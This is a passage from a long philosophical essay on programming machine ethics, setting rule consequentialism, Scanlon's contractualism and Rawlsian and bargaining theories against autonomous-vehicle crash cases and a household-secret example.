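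Software weakens much of this reply. A program can hold thousands of exceptions and is easy to copy. A vehicle gains nothing by misapplying an exception, although its manufacturer might gain by writing exceptions that favour paying passengers over pedestrians. Engineers still have to test the exceptions, and testing gets harder as exceptions interact. But Hooker's argument now rests mainly on the need for assurance. Someone stepping onto a crossing needs to predict what the traffic will do, and a vehicle that weighs every case on its merits is hard to predict. The best code for vehicles could therefore be far more detailed than the best code for people, and how close it comes to act consequentialism depends on how much predictability is worth.

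### How many people must accept the rules?

Early rule consequentialists judged a moral code by what would happen if everyone obeyed it. Assuming full obedience removes the problems that many moral rules exist to solve. If everyone obeyed and knew that everyone else did too, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and bring no benefit, so the best code would leave them out.

Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, recounts a worse case from Parfit. A rule against ever using violence would work very well if everyone followed it, but in the actual world it would stop people from defending anyone against the violent. Adding an exception does not reliably help. Suppose a rule forbids violence unless someone else is violent first, and then requires killing as many people as possible. If everyone complies, the exception never applies, so this rule scores as well as pacifism.

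Hooker therefore sets the acceptance rate at about 90%, which is high enough to preserve the idea that morality is for everyone and low enough to make room for rules about wrongdoers. Michael Ridge finds the number arbitrary and would score each code by its average expected value over all rates of acceptance. He also argues that rules designed for 90% acceptance may suit societies with other rates badly. For example, preaching morality to one's neighbours is arrogant if 90% of them already accept good rules, but it may be necessary if only 60% do. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the 90% code's rules about doing good and preventing disaster would already require preaching in the 60% case.

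They also show how a single rate can distort an average:

| Share who accept the code | Value of code A | Value of code B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

Ridge's method selects code B, even though it does harm at every rate except 100%.

Smith proposes scoring each code at the acceptance rate where it does best. People who teach a code can choose how hard to promote it, and beyond some point winning over one more person is no longer worth it. A code that does best at 75% acceptance may then beat a rival that does best at 80%. However, Smith later argues that none of the three proposals works.

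One problem arises when the right act depends on what others do. Suppose three factories stand on a river that can absorb waste from only one of them. A sensible code would tell each owner to burn the waste, at some expense, if exactly one of the others is discharging, and otherwise to discharge it. All three owners comply if two burn their waste and one discharges, which leaves the river healthy. They also comply if all three discharge, since no owner can then save the river alone. Universal acceptance of the code can therefore leave the river either clean or poisoned, so the code has no definite score.

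The other problem is that people can reject a code in many ways. Smith compares two codes in a group of two people, one who accepts the code and one who rejects it. If the rejecter acts from self-interest, the first code scores 160 and the second 175. If the rejecter follows the prevailing morality, the first scores 80 and the second 70, which reverses the ranking.

Podgorski thinks adjusting the acceptance rate doesn't fix the underlying mistake. In his example, one device will produce enormous happiness if everyone accepts an unconditional rule to do a jumping jack at noon. Another will destroy the world if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while acceptance is less than universal, as it in fact is. The rule has the best consequences at 100% acceptance, so a theory that evaluates rules at that rate requires a jumping jack that destroys the world. Changing the trigger from 100% to 90% creates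 the same problem for Hooker's theory, and similar devices defeat Ridge's and Smith's theories.

The devices are absurd, but they exaggerate a feature of ordinary rules such as pacifism, which has wonderful effects at one level of acceptance and terrible effects at others. Podgorski argues that the problem arises because these theories derive what one person should do from worlds that person cannot bring about. Judging by the actual effects of that person's own compliance would avoid the disaster, but it would lead back to act consequentialism. The objection applies to contractualist and Kantian theories as well as rule consequentialism, because they too derive duties from what would happen if people in general behaved in a certain way. *Solving the ideal worlds problem* groups all three as "pattern-dependent views".

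### When identical software makes compliance real

A developer who sends the same update to a million vehicles can make all of them follow a rule, whereas no single driver can make even 90% of drivers accept one. Because the developer can choose a world in which the whole fleet complies, Podgorski's objection loses most of its force. But rule consequentialism also becomes much less distinct from act consequentialism, since choosing the rule with the best results across the fleet is the same as choosing the act of installation with the best results. The two theories then differ only over what an individual vehicle should do.

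The acceptance rate also stops being arbitrary. If every vehicle will run the same program, a code like Hooker and Fletcher's code B may be the right choice, since it does best at 100% acceptance. But some vehicles will have faulty sensors or software that is outdated or tampered with. A code scored at exactly 100% could contain a disastrous instruction for handling them, just as the pacifist's code could contain a murderous exception. The developer should use the best estimate of the actual rate, perhaps 99.9%, and check what happens in the remaining cases.

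Shared software can solve the river problem too. Three identical programs with identical information will make the same choice, so all three factories could discharge their waste. A developer who foresees this can add a tie-breaker, such as letting the factory with the lowest serial number discharge its waste while the others burn theirs. Two vehicles heading for the same gap in traffic need a similar instruction.

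Uniformity also means that every vehicle makes the same mistake, whereas human drivers would misjudge the risk in different directions. If the vehicles' sensors overestimate the risk to each of the five as 0.3 when it is really 0.15, each swerve adds 0.15 expected deaths instead of preventing 0.6. Over 100 such emergencies, the fleet causes 15 more expected deaths than it would by staying on course, before counting C.

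Most roads will also carry human drivers, so Smith's question about people who reject the code applies to them. It is easier to answer here than in general because developers can observe how human drivers behave. Developers should not install rules that would be ideal only if human drivers followed them too. For example, vehicles that leave tiny gaps because everyone ought to keep to their lane will crash into drivers who leave theirs.

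It is less clear whether machines and people should have the same code. Hooker assumes that the basic rules are the same for everyone, and Hooker and Fletcher exclude future generations whose natures technology has changed. The code is simple because human children must be able to learn it, which is a poor reason to limit a computer. Chappell asks why a theory based on good results should insist on uniformity, since different agents may do better with different principles. Parfit answered that moral truths are true for everyone. In many cases a shared principle could satisfy both views. For example, "drive no faster than you can safely stop" already requires different speeds from agents with different reaction times.

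### Maxims and when to override them

A vehicle with half a second to act may not have time even to compare its options. For agents with limited computing power, Agrawal and Danks propose maxim consequentialism, a procedure in which the agent follows maxims by default and sometimes overrides them. They derive it from an act-consequentialist criterion of rightness, which they assume but do not endorse. Chess players similarly try to control the centre of the board, but will give it up if they see a way to force checkmate in three moves.

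The agent makes up to two decisions. It first decides whether to think about overriding the maxim at all, and only if it does think about it does it decide whether to go ahead. Let U(o) be how much better or worse overriding would turn out than following the maxim. The value of stopping to think is

VOC = Σₒ P(o) × max{0, U(o)}

where VOC stands for "value of computation". Bad outcomes count as zero because an agent that discovers them in time will simply follow the maxim. Thinking is worthwhile only if VOC exceeds its cost. In Agrawal and Danks's example, overriding is equally likely to gain or lose 2N units, so VOC is ½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N. When N is tiny, the agent should follow the maxim immediately.

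Suppose a vehicle's maxim is to stay on course, and its first estimate gives even odds that swerving would prevent 0.6 expected deaths or add 0.6. The value of computation (VOC) is then 0.3. If the delay for a better estimate would add 0.1 expected deaths, because the vehicle is getting closer to everyone, it should make the estimate. If the delay would add 0.4, it should stay on course.

The procedure avoids rule worship because the agent overrides the maxim when enough is at stake and further thought shows that it should. It also avoids collapse, because the agent does not reconsider every case or need a maxim for every exception. However, calculating VOC takes time, and so does deciding whether to calculate it. Agrawal and Danks reply that agents only approximate the calculation, and they cite evidence that people do this when they learn habits and make choices. A vehicle would have to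 be given this skill, but developers could work out in advance which kinds of emergency justify further calculation.

Agrawal and Danks also consider how an agent with little time should estimate a risk. In Russian roulette, five chambers out of six bring a small thrill and the sixth brings death. An agent that imagines ten random outcomes has about an 84% chance of including the death and refusing to play, and it needs 51 to reach 99.99%. Agrawal and Danks recommend sampling extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, and report that one sample is then enough. Their formula does not support that figure. With only two possible outcomes, it gives each an even chance of selection, so reaching 99.99% would take 14 samples. That is still far fewer than 51, which would help a vehicle that has to predict a crash from a handful of simulations.

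Maxim consequentialism does not protect the healthy man in Transplant. The surgeon has time to think, killing the man would save a net four lives, and if the killing really would stay secret, the procedure recommends overriding the maxim against it. Hooker's theory can forbid the killing because its rules determine what is wrong, whereas a maxim only helps an agent find the act with the best consequences.

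The brake failure also poses a difficulty, because a vehicle that evaluates only the crash in front of it will override its maxim whenever swerving clearly saves 0.6 expected deaths. If every vehicle runs the same procedure, the public will soon learn that vehicles swerve onto pavements, and the whole of C will follow. The override procedure is therefore itself a policy, and its developer still has to check whether 0.6n exceeds C.

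## Principles no one could reasonably reject: Scanlon's contractualism

Rule consequentialism protects the man on the pavement only if a policy of protecting people in his position does more good overall. If he asks why he should face a 0.9 risk, the only answer is that a policy of swerving does more good than harm overall. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an adequate answer must address the man's own reasons for objecting.

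### Justifying a principle to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, Scanlon says that an act is wrong if any set of general principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about what people have reason to accept or reject, and these facts do not change when someone objects out of spite or keeps quiet out of shyness.

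Scanlon's formula may allow more than one set of principles. Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, suggests that to reject a set, in Scanlon's sense, is to refuse to accept it as a justification for what people do. On this reading, someone can follow one acceptable set without rejecting another, and an act is wrong only if every acceptable set forbids it. If a vehicle's brakes fail, both staying on course and swerving could then be permissible.

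Scanlon wants the theory to explain both which acts are wrong and why people should care about right and wrong. He argues that we should care because we have good reason to want to live with others on terms we can justify to each of them. If someone objects to a principle, we can reply that it takes their reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Scanlon admits that some people will find this foundation too shallow, and says he does not see how to dig deeper.

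Scanlon's test depends heavily on the word "reasonably", which requires objectors to consider other people's reasons as well as their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reasonable person withdraws their objection to a principle that burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else more. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus also requires rules to be justifiable to everybody, but judges this by each person's own standards. Scanlon objects that a single person who thought the poor undeserving could then veto any duty to help them.

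People assess principles instead of single acts because they care about more than what happens to them on one occasion. Suppose a principle allowed us to break a promise whenever somebody else would gain more than the person we promised. Each breach might do some good, but no one could rely on a promise again. Everyone therefore has a reason to reject that principle, although a narrower exception for someone in serious need might be acceptable. Scanlon uses Mill's term "security" for what people want here.

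Security also helps with Transplant. If we compare only what each person stands to lose on the day, the healthy man and each of the five patients are tied, since each could lose his life. Scanlon discusses a milder case of Parfit's, in which Grey could give White an organ, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. If morality required such gifts, White could not count on keeping the organ, since the next person who needed it more could claim it. Everybody is both a possible donor and a possible recipient. Scanlon concludes that the power to demand organs is not worth enough to justify rejecting a principle that lets people keep their own, though he allows that others may disagree.

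A rule consequentialist could say something similar about organs, but would count security as part of a total, whereas Scanlon counts it as something each person wants for their own life. He thinks this also prevents the collapse into act consequentialism that threatens rule consequentialism. Doing slightly more good in one case isn't enough to justify an exception, because the exception is itself a principle and has to survive everyone's objections to living under it, including the objection that it would make them less secure.

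### Which reasons count

Scanlon limits the reasons people can use to reject a principle. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) summarise the limits by saying that reasons must be personal, individual and generic.

A personal reason concerns what a principle would do to somebody's life. This excludes what Scanlon calls impersonal values. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples. If swerving would also destroy an ancient oak, the loss of the tree is not in itself a reason to reject a principle requiring vehicles to swerve, although someone could object to losing its shade. Animals fall outside the test too, because Scanlon intends it for beings who can accept or reject principles. He thinks an animal's suffering gives us moral reasons of another kind, so a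 developer would need a separate rule for a dog in the road.

An individual reason is one that a person can give on their own behalf. None of the five people on the road can object that there are five of them, because each would suffer only their own death. Philosophers disagree about whether contractualists can make numbers count in some other way.

Generic reasons are those that anyone in the same position would have. Suikkanen (2005) explains in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* that we have to rely on general knowledge of what people have reason to want, because we do not know who will end up in which position. People have reason to want to avoid injury, to be able to rely on assurances, and to have time for their own projects and friends. A pedestrian can therefore object to being hit by a car, but his personal hatred of electric cars does not give him a further objection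 to being hit by one.

Within these limits, people can still object on grounds other than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. The person who loses out can object to the racist principle because it treats race as a reason to impose the burden. People could therefore reasonably reject a crash program that used race to choose its victims, even if it killed no more people than a lottery would.

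### Making the strongest complaint as weak as possible

The usual simplification of Scanlon's test turns it into a competition between principles. Suikkanen describes it as an imaginary game in which people give their reasons against each proposed principle, and the one that attracts the weakest complaints wins. Let cᵢ(P) be the strength of person i's complaint against principle P. The rule is to choose the principle for which

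maxᵢ cᵢ(P)

is lowest. If we measure complaints in the brake-failure case by the risk of death, the strongest complaint against staying on course is 0.3 and the strongest against swerving is 0.9, so the vehicle should stay on course. Ex ante prioritarianism with a very large k gives the same verdict, but it still relies on a sum, whereas the contractualist never adds anything up.

The formula needs a number for every complaint, but Scanlon doubts that reasons have strengths we could measure separately and then compare. His test needs only yes-or-no answers to questions of the form "Is this person's reason sufficient to reject the principle, given these opposing reasons?" A programmer could store the answers in a table, but it would soon become unmanageable. For ten kinds of reason, a scale would need only ten numbers, while the table would need 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 entries to set each kind against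 every combination of the others, even before considering how many people have each reason.

Scanlon also now thinks he was wrong to compare only the strongest complaint on each side, because a principle is supposed to take everyone's reasons into account. Programs that make this comparison are therefore closer to his 1998 view than to his 2025 view.

### From values to a verdict

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to formalize Scanlon's theory. They use ASPIC⁺, an existing method for building arguments from premises and rules and determining which arguments survive attack. Their four-step procedure treats the comparison of people's reasons as a form of virtual bargaining, an imagined negotiation among everyone the action affects.

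1. For each person, value and relevant fact, the program records a weight that represents how strongly the person thinks the fact promotes or violates the value. Each combination is a possible moral reason.
2. Each person also has a limit for each value. The program discards any reason whose weight falls below the limit.
3. Each remaining reason can become the basis of an argument for or against the action. An argument normally contains one moral reason, which belongs to one person, together with the plain facts that make it a legitimate objection.
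4. Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and the one with the greater weight defeats the other. Several weaker arguments cannot combine to defeat a stronger one.

The facts in step 3 prevent people from using someone else's complaint as their own. If an action would injure one person, for example, a second person cannot cite that injury as an objection, however much they care about well-being. The system also forbids any argument from using the verdict as a premise, since the reasoning could then become circular.

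In step 4, the program compares everyone's arguments within a single shared system. An earlier method gave each person a separate system and accepted only the arguments that survived in all of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues reject this as too cautious. Their example is a car that must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. Under the earlier method, the owner's weak objection to the scratch could be enough to leave the car without a verdict.

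They illustrate the whole procedure with a domestic secret. A household machine knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. Another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, is talking to the machine, which has to decide whether to disclose what it knows. The only values considered are privacy and autonomy, and the limit is 2 for both people and both values.

| Value | Smoker's weight | Partner's weight |
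|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason has a weight of 1, so the program discards it and keeps the other three reasons. Under one rule, a person has a privacy concern if the information belongs to them and someone else would receive it. Under a second, the machine should not disclose the information if that person also considers it sensitive. Together these rules give the smoker an argument against disclosure with a weight of 3. A third rule supports disclosure to a recipient who cares about autonomy, since better information allows better choices, and it gives the partner an argument with a weight of 2. The smoker's autonomy reason produces no argument, because the smoker is not the recipient. The smoker's argument outweighs the partner's and defeats it, so the machine keeps the secret.

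A fourth rule cancels the privacy argument if the owner of the information consents. Applying the same rules to variants of the case gives these results:

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Original weights | Do not disclose |
| The smoker has consented | Disclose |
| The partner's autonomy weight is 3 | No verdict, because each argument defeats the other |
| The partner's autonomy weight is 4 | Disclose |
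| Five relatives are listening, each with an autonomy weight of 2 | Do not disclose |

The system is transparent because anyone who dislikes a verdict can find the rule or number responsible. But Marcos-Vidal and colleagues offer a worked example and no experiment, and they acknowledge several gaps. The most serious is that the connection between the strength of an argument and reasonable rejection remains informal. Showing that 3 is greater than 2 does not establish that the partner could not reasonably reject a principle that lets machines keep such secrets.

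People could also manipulate the result. If the people affected supply the weights, a partner who understands the system can claim an autonomy weight of 4 and be told about the cigarette. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually set the weights or infer them from the context. That would prevent the simplest kind of cheating, but it would let the designer decide whose complaint is stronger, which is what the household disagrees about.

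The possibility of manipulation points to a deeper departure from Scanlon. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues try to satisfy the generic limit by using values that anyone could appeal to, such as privacy. But the weights represent how strongly a particular person feels, so an unusually secretive smoker gets a stronger argument than an ordinary one in the same position. Under Scanlon's test, the argument's strength would depend on how much reason anyone has to want such a lapse kept from a partner, so exaggerating one's feelings would make no difference.

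The filter raises a similar difficulty, because it discards reasons only for being weak. Scanlon thinks a reason's relevance also depends on the decision and on how the people involved are related. A football fan's wish to watch a match without interruption is relevant when a television company schedules its maintenance, but not when the company has to interrupt the broadcast to rescue a technician in great pain. The wish is equally strong in both cases, so no fixed threshold of strength could count it in the first and discard it in the second.

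Marcos-Vidal and colleagues also mention limits on the system's scope. It gives a single verdict, with no chance for people to answer each other or change their minds. It evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot account for how a machine that keeps one small secret every day may eventually leave the partner with a false picture of the household. Scanlon's theory evaluates principles partly to capture burdens that build up like this. The system also cannot take into account a value that is missing from its list. In the cigarette example, nobody entered health as a value, so the verdict ignores it. Reasoning in ASPIC⁺ is computationally hard in general. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest using a large language model to pick out the arguments that matter in a given case, but they have not yet analysed how much computation this would save.

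### Earlier programs

Computer scientists had been interested in Scanlon's theory for some time. *Significant moral facets amenable to logic programming* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2016) includes it among the accounts of moral permissibility that suit logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. A logic program can treat a principle as a rule with exceptions and withdraw its conclusion when new evidence shows that an exception applies, as a court might when a defendant turns out to have acted in self-defence. This fits Scanlon's account of promises, which bind us unless there is a good enough reason to break them. But a programmer still has to specify which reasons are good enough. The 2026 framework at least makes the competing reasons explicit and compares them, instead of starting from a finished list of exceptions.

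Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral agents as relational systems*, propose a contract-based model of moral thinking for AI. They argue that utilitarian algorithms give too little weight to autonomy and to how benefits and burdens are distributed. Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2025), in *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent*, implement a related idea in a simulated cleaning robot, Sweepy. The robot begins with predefined norms for how pairs of agents should treat each other and adjusts its behaviour in response to user feedback. In simulations, it learned to adapt to different situations and individual preferences.

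Unlike the 2026 framework, Sweepy can learn from the people it works for. However, their feedback shows what they like, and a user may like something that another member of the household could reasonably reject. Sweepy is also given its norms as an input. If those norms already specify who may be disturbed by vacuuming and when, the robot is applying an agreement that somebody else worked out. The 2026 framework is more flexible because it starts from values, which can produce objections to actions that no existing norm covers.

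### Does "reasonable" already contain the answer?

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues stipulate the smoker's 3 and the partner's 2. A designer who thought the partner ought to know about the cigarette could have swapped the numbers, and the machine would have disclosed it. Critics have long made a parallel objection to Scanlon's theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, anyone can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrong acts, so we have to know which acts are wrong before we can use the test, and by then we do not need it. Judith Thomson made the point in 1990 with the example of torturing babies for fun, which is wrong because it is cruel, whatever anyone might agree to.

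Contractualists have a good answer to this version of the objection. "It is wrong" cannot be a reason for rejecting a principle, because wrongness is not something that happens to a person. Suikkanen extends the answer to words like "cruel", which both describe an act and condemn it. Cruel acts cause severe physical or psychological damage, and the victim can object to the damage itself. Calling the act cruel adds that nobody has a strong enough reason to justify the damage. A programmer can apply this answer by giving the machine facts about injuries, pain and broken assurances rather than labels such as "cruel" and "unfair".

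The comparison of complaints is harder to defend. Under Scanlon's Rescue Principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Applying the principle requires deciding how large a moderate sacrifice can be, and critics suspect that people rely on their existing beliefs about how much they owe to strangers when they decide this.

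Adams illustrates this objection with an example of harmless free riding. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as most people keep off it, and one person walks across while everyone else goes round. Scanlon thinks this is unfair, so we can reject a principle that permits it. Adams replies that some unfairness is too trivial for morality to forbid. Scanlon must therefore mean that crossing the lawn is unfair enough for us to be right to forbid it, which is very close to saying that it is wrong. Adams also notes that Scanlon, in his book, described reasonableness as "an idea with moral content" and recognised that this invites the charge of circularity.

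Adams thinks a criterion of right and wrong can rely on other moral judgments, so circularity is a serious worry for Scanlon only because he also wants to explain what wrongness is. For a programmer, even a criterion is a problem if applying it takes judgment, because a person can make the judgment when the occasion arises, but a program must be given either the judgment or a method for reaching it. Scanlon allows that there is often no rule for deciding whether a reason is weighty enough to justify breaking a promise. Rule consequentialists face a similar problem when they ask what counts as a disaster, but they can settle the question by estimating which version of the rule would do the most good, a method unavailable to contractualists because they don't choose principles by total good.

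Scanlon replies that reasonableness is not a moral idea. On his account, something is reasonable if a person has sufficient reason for it, given a certain range of considerations. Someone who refuses to believe clear evidence is unreasonable but not immoral. The moral content of contractualism comes from the choice of which reasons to consider and from the requirement to treat similar reasons as equally important, whoever has them. Scanlon accepts that these are moral conditions but denies that they make the theory circular, because they do not assume an answer to whether any particular act is wrong. Saying that Grey may keep his organ because he has a right to it would be a failure, since White could ask why that right should matter to him. The theory is supposed to give White reasons that he and Grey share.

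This reply explains how the theory can begin from some moral assumptions without assuming its conclusions. It leaves open whether judging a reason "sufficient" is itself a moral judgment, and Scanlon looks for a way to check. He asks the prudential question of whether a person thinking only of himself would give up secure possession of his own organs in return for the power to demand other people's. If prudential questions like this always had the same answers as questions about which principles people could reasonably reject, we could settle moral questions without making any moral judgment about sufficiency.

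Scanlon finds that the two answers can differ. A person might have good enough reason to choose either way, and choosing for oneself is different from removing everyone else's choice. This may be true of the brake-failure case, where someone who spends equal time on roads and pavements might sensibly prefer either vehicles that swerve or pavements that are always safe. Neither preference shows that other people would be unreasonable to want the opposite.

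Scanlon also concedes that judgments about sufficient reasons are sometimes less clear than the verdicts they are supposed to explain. Hardly anyone doubts that Grey may keep his organ, but how to balance the desire to keep one's organs against the desire to be able to claim other people's is much less obvious. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility* (2025), Scanlon says that the moral content of these judgments is the theory's main source of difficulty and that he is still struggling with it.

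One way to avoid the circle is to measure every complaint only by effects on well-being. Adams points out that Scanlon considered this option and rejected it because it oversimplifies morality. It works fairly well for the brake failure, where the figures 0.3 and 0.9 come from a model of the road and do not depend on anyone's opinion about what the vehicle should do. But it leaves the program unable to recognise a complaint about being chosen by race. It also does not help much with the cigarette, because the smoker's main complaint is about who should control the information, which may have little to do with anyone's well-being.

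A developer who needs such weights can at least make it harder to choose them to get a desired verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues assign a separate weight to each combination of person, value and fact, so a developer could pick new weights for every case. Scanlon's principles apply to everyone in the same kind of situation. If the program attached its weights to kinds of situation, such as telling a partner about a minor lapse, the weights that protect the smoker would also have to protect the partner's secrets from the smoker.

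## Agreements people would reach by bargaining: Rawlsian and resource-rational contractualism

A developer who cannot say how strong each complaint should be could instead ask what the affected people would agree to. In Scanlon's theory, people look for principles they can justify to one another. Bargaining theories, which philosophers often call contractarian, assume only that each person wants to do well, and they build fairness into the conditions under which people choose. Self-interest is easier to program than reasonableness, because a program that can estimate survival chances can also work out which option a selfish person would prefer. The programmer still has to decide what the imagined parties know about their own situation and what happens if they fail to agree.

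### Choosing without knowing one's place

John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from an "original position" in which nobody knows whose life they will lead. Rawls thought they would play safe and follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-placed person does best. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, turns this into a procedure for a vehicle that must endanger somebody:

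1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each available action.
2. Find the lowest of these chances for each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.

If the vehicle with failed brakes stays on course, the lowest chance of survival is the 0.7 that each of the five people on the road has. If it swerves, the lowest is the pedestrian's 0.1. The vehicle therefore stays on course, and it would do the same if there were fifty people on the road.

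Leben defends the approach more broadly in *Ethics for Robots*. Our moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of how self-interested organisms can cooperate, and Leben thinks engineers should tackle that problem directly instead of building machines that simulate the psychology. If Leben is right, an odd-feeling verdict is weaker evidence against an algorithm than most philosophers assume.

Maximin often produces ties. In Switch, somebody is certain to die whichever way the trolley goes, so the lowest chance of survival is zero on both tracks. The usual tie-breaker, leximin, compares the second-worst-off person in each outcome. That person dies if the trolley continues but lives if the bystander diverts it, so the bystander should divert it. But the survival chances in Footbridge and Transplant are the same as in Switch, so a robot surgeon that followed leximin would kill the healthy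 man, as it would under the expected-harm rule.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that we have reason to reject Leben's account of how a vehicle morally ought to allocate risks when it cannot avoid putting someone at risk.

Maximin looks least attractive when a tiny gain for the worst-placed person greatly harms everyone else. Suppose one manoeuvre gives one person a 0.10 chance of survival and leaves five others perfectly safe, while another gives all six a 0.11 chance. Maximin selects the second, which raises expected deaths from 0.9 to 5.34. Selfish people also seem unlikely to agree to this, because someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a 0.85 chance of surviving the first manoeuvre and a 0.11 chance of surviving the second.

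A Rawlsian can reply that people in the original position have no grounds for thinking each place equally likely, so they cannot calculate the 0.85. But Leben's algorithm lets them use the probability that a given collision would kill them. Without such probabilities, they would compare only the worst possible outcomes, and every manoeuvre with any risk of death would tie. The parties therefore have to use probabilities about the crash but refuse to use any about who they will be. Rawls had reasons for such caution when people were choosing the basic institutions of a whole society, where a bad outcome could mean a lifetime of servitude. It is less clear why anyone should be that cautious about which of six places they will occupy in a crash, when the harm they fear is the same in each.

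### Harm minimisation as a selfish choice

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller also start from self-interest but conclude that cars should minimise total harm. Hübner and White (2018) set out this argument in detail in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* before criticising it. The first of its two stages gives the reasons why car owners should not choose their own crash settings.

Suppose that two drivers each own a self-driving car, and that each car will face one emergency involving the other. A car that protects its owner exposes the owner to a 1% risk of death and the other driver to 5%. A car that minimises harm exposes its owner to 2% and the other driver to 1%. Adding up the first driver's risks over the two emergencies gives these totals:

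| First driver's setting | Second driver minimises harm | Second driver protects self |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 3% | 7% |
| Protect self | 2% | 6% |

Each driver is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other does, so both choose it and both face a 6% risk when they could have faced 3%. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller add that even people who would gladly minimise harm if others did the same will choose the selfish setting, because they do not want to be exploited. Both kinds of driver therefore have reason to want a single mandatory setting.

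The second stage is to work out what that setting should be. Gogoll and Müller think each person should treat all the positions in a future accident as equally likely, since nobody can tell which one they will occupy. The setting that minimises total harm then gives everyone the lowest risk, as it did for the six road users who had to choose before learning their places. Hübner and White point out that the economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Someone with an equal chance of every position maximises their own expected utility by maximising the group's average utility.

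But the two arguments use ignorance differently. Harsanyi holds that a fair judge of social arrangements is morally required to ignore their own place, even if they know it. Gogoll and Müller treat ignorance as a fact about road users, but road users are only partly ignorant of their place. Let w be someone's chance of being the pedestrian in the brake-failure case, given that they will be one of the six. Their risk is 0.9w if the car swerves and 0.3(1 − w) if it stays on course, so they should prefer swerving only if w is below 0.25. With equal chances, w is 1/6 and everyone prefers swerving. Someone who walks everywhere and seldom steps off the pavement could easily have a w above 0.25, and agreeing to a rule of swerving would then be against their interests.

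### The survival lottery

Hübner and White object that the argument would also justify John Harris's "survival lottery", in which every member of society has a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer draws a number and doctors kill its holder to save them. The lottery is more likely to save any given person than to kill them, so selfish people who know only the odds should welcome it, but most of us think it would be monstrous.

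According to Hübner and White, the calculation leaves out the difference between people already involved in an emergency and people who are not. A car should not plough into a café to save its passengers, even if that would reduce the number of deaths. Gogoll and Müller leave open in a footnote who counts as affected by a crash, and whether pedestrians do. Hübner and White reply that the theory gives them no principled way to exclude bystanders, because each of us is as likely to be a bystander as anyone else.

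They offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved, taken from Foot and Thomson. On the first, a person is uninvolved if the vehicle would not have hurt them had it taken no action. Such people have a right against interference, whereas those in the vehicle's path have only a weaker right to assistance. On the second, people are uninvolved if they can legitimately expect to be safe where they are, have not chosen to enter traffic and do not benefit from self-driving cars. In Thomson's example of this kind of claim, the mayor has invited someone to picnic on a side track and promised them safety, while the five men on the main track are workers who accepted the danger for higher pay. If it is the mayor who can divert the trolley, he should not send it towards his guest.

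The pedestrian in the brake-failure case is uninvolved under both definitions, so the vehicle should stay on course. A motorist in the next lane is uninvolved under the first definition but involved under the second. Hübner and White do not choose between the definitions, but a programmer would have to.

Hübner and White acknowledge a further problem with the first definition. If a car is like Foot's tram driver, who will injure people on either track, the right against interference does not favour the pedestrian over the five. Hübner and White answer that whoever designs the algorithm is arguably more like Thomson's bystander. But the bystander had no part in putting the trolley on the track, whereas a manufacturer put the car on the road. The second definition therefore seems more promising.

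Self-interest probably does leave room for such protections. Hübner and White themselves recommend their proposal to people who want to be sure that in some positions nobody will ever target them. Selfish people who want that assurance can bargain for it, much as Scanlon's parties value secure possession of their organs. But they would probably limit what they would give up for it, whereas Hübner and White want a protection that holds however many lives are at stake.

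### The Nash product

So far the parties have chosen without knowing, or while ignoring, who they are. They can also bargain with full knowledge of their own interests. The standard model of such a bargain comes from the mathematician John Nash. Let Δuᵢ(x) be how much better off person i would be under arrangement x than without any agreement. The parties should settle on the arrangement with the highest Nash product,

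Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

provided that nobody ends up worse off than without a deal. The proviso is essential because two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so an arrangement that ruined two people could otherwise score very well.

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how contractualism differs from utilitarianism with an example in which two people must divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second.

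| Tokens to the first person | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | $4 | $12 | 16 | 48 |
| 5 | $5 | $10 | 15 | 50 |
| 6 | $6 | $8 | 14 | 48 |

The sum is highest when the second person takes everything, but the first would never agree to that. The product is highest when they take five each. An equal split would still give the highest product if each token were worth $200 to the second person, because multiplying one person's gains by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant. This is an advantage for a programmer, who can use the Nash product without comparing one person's utility with another's, as adding up harms requires.

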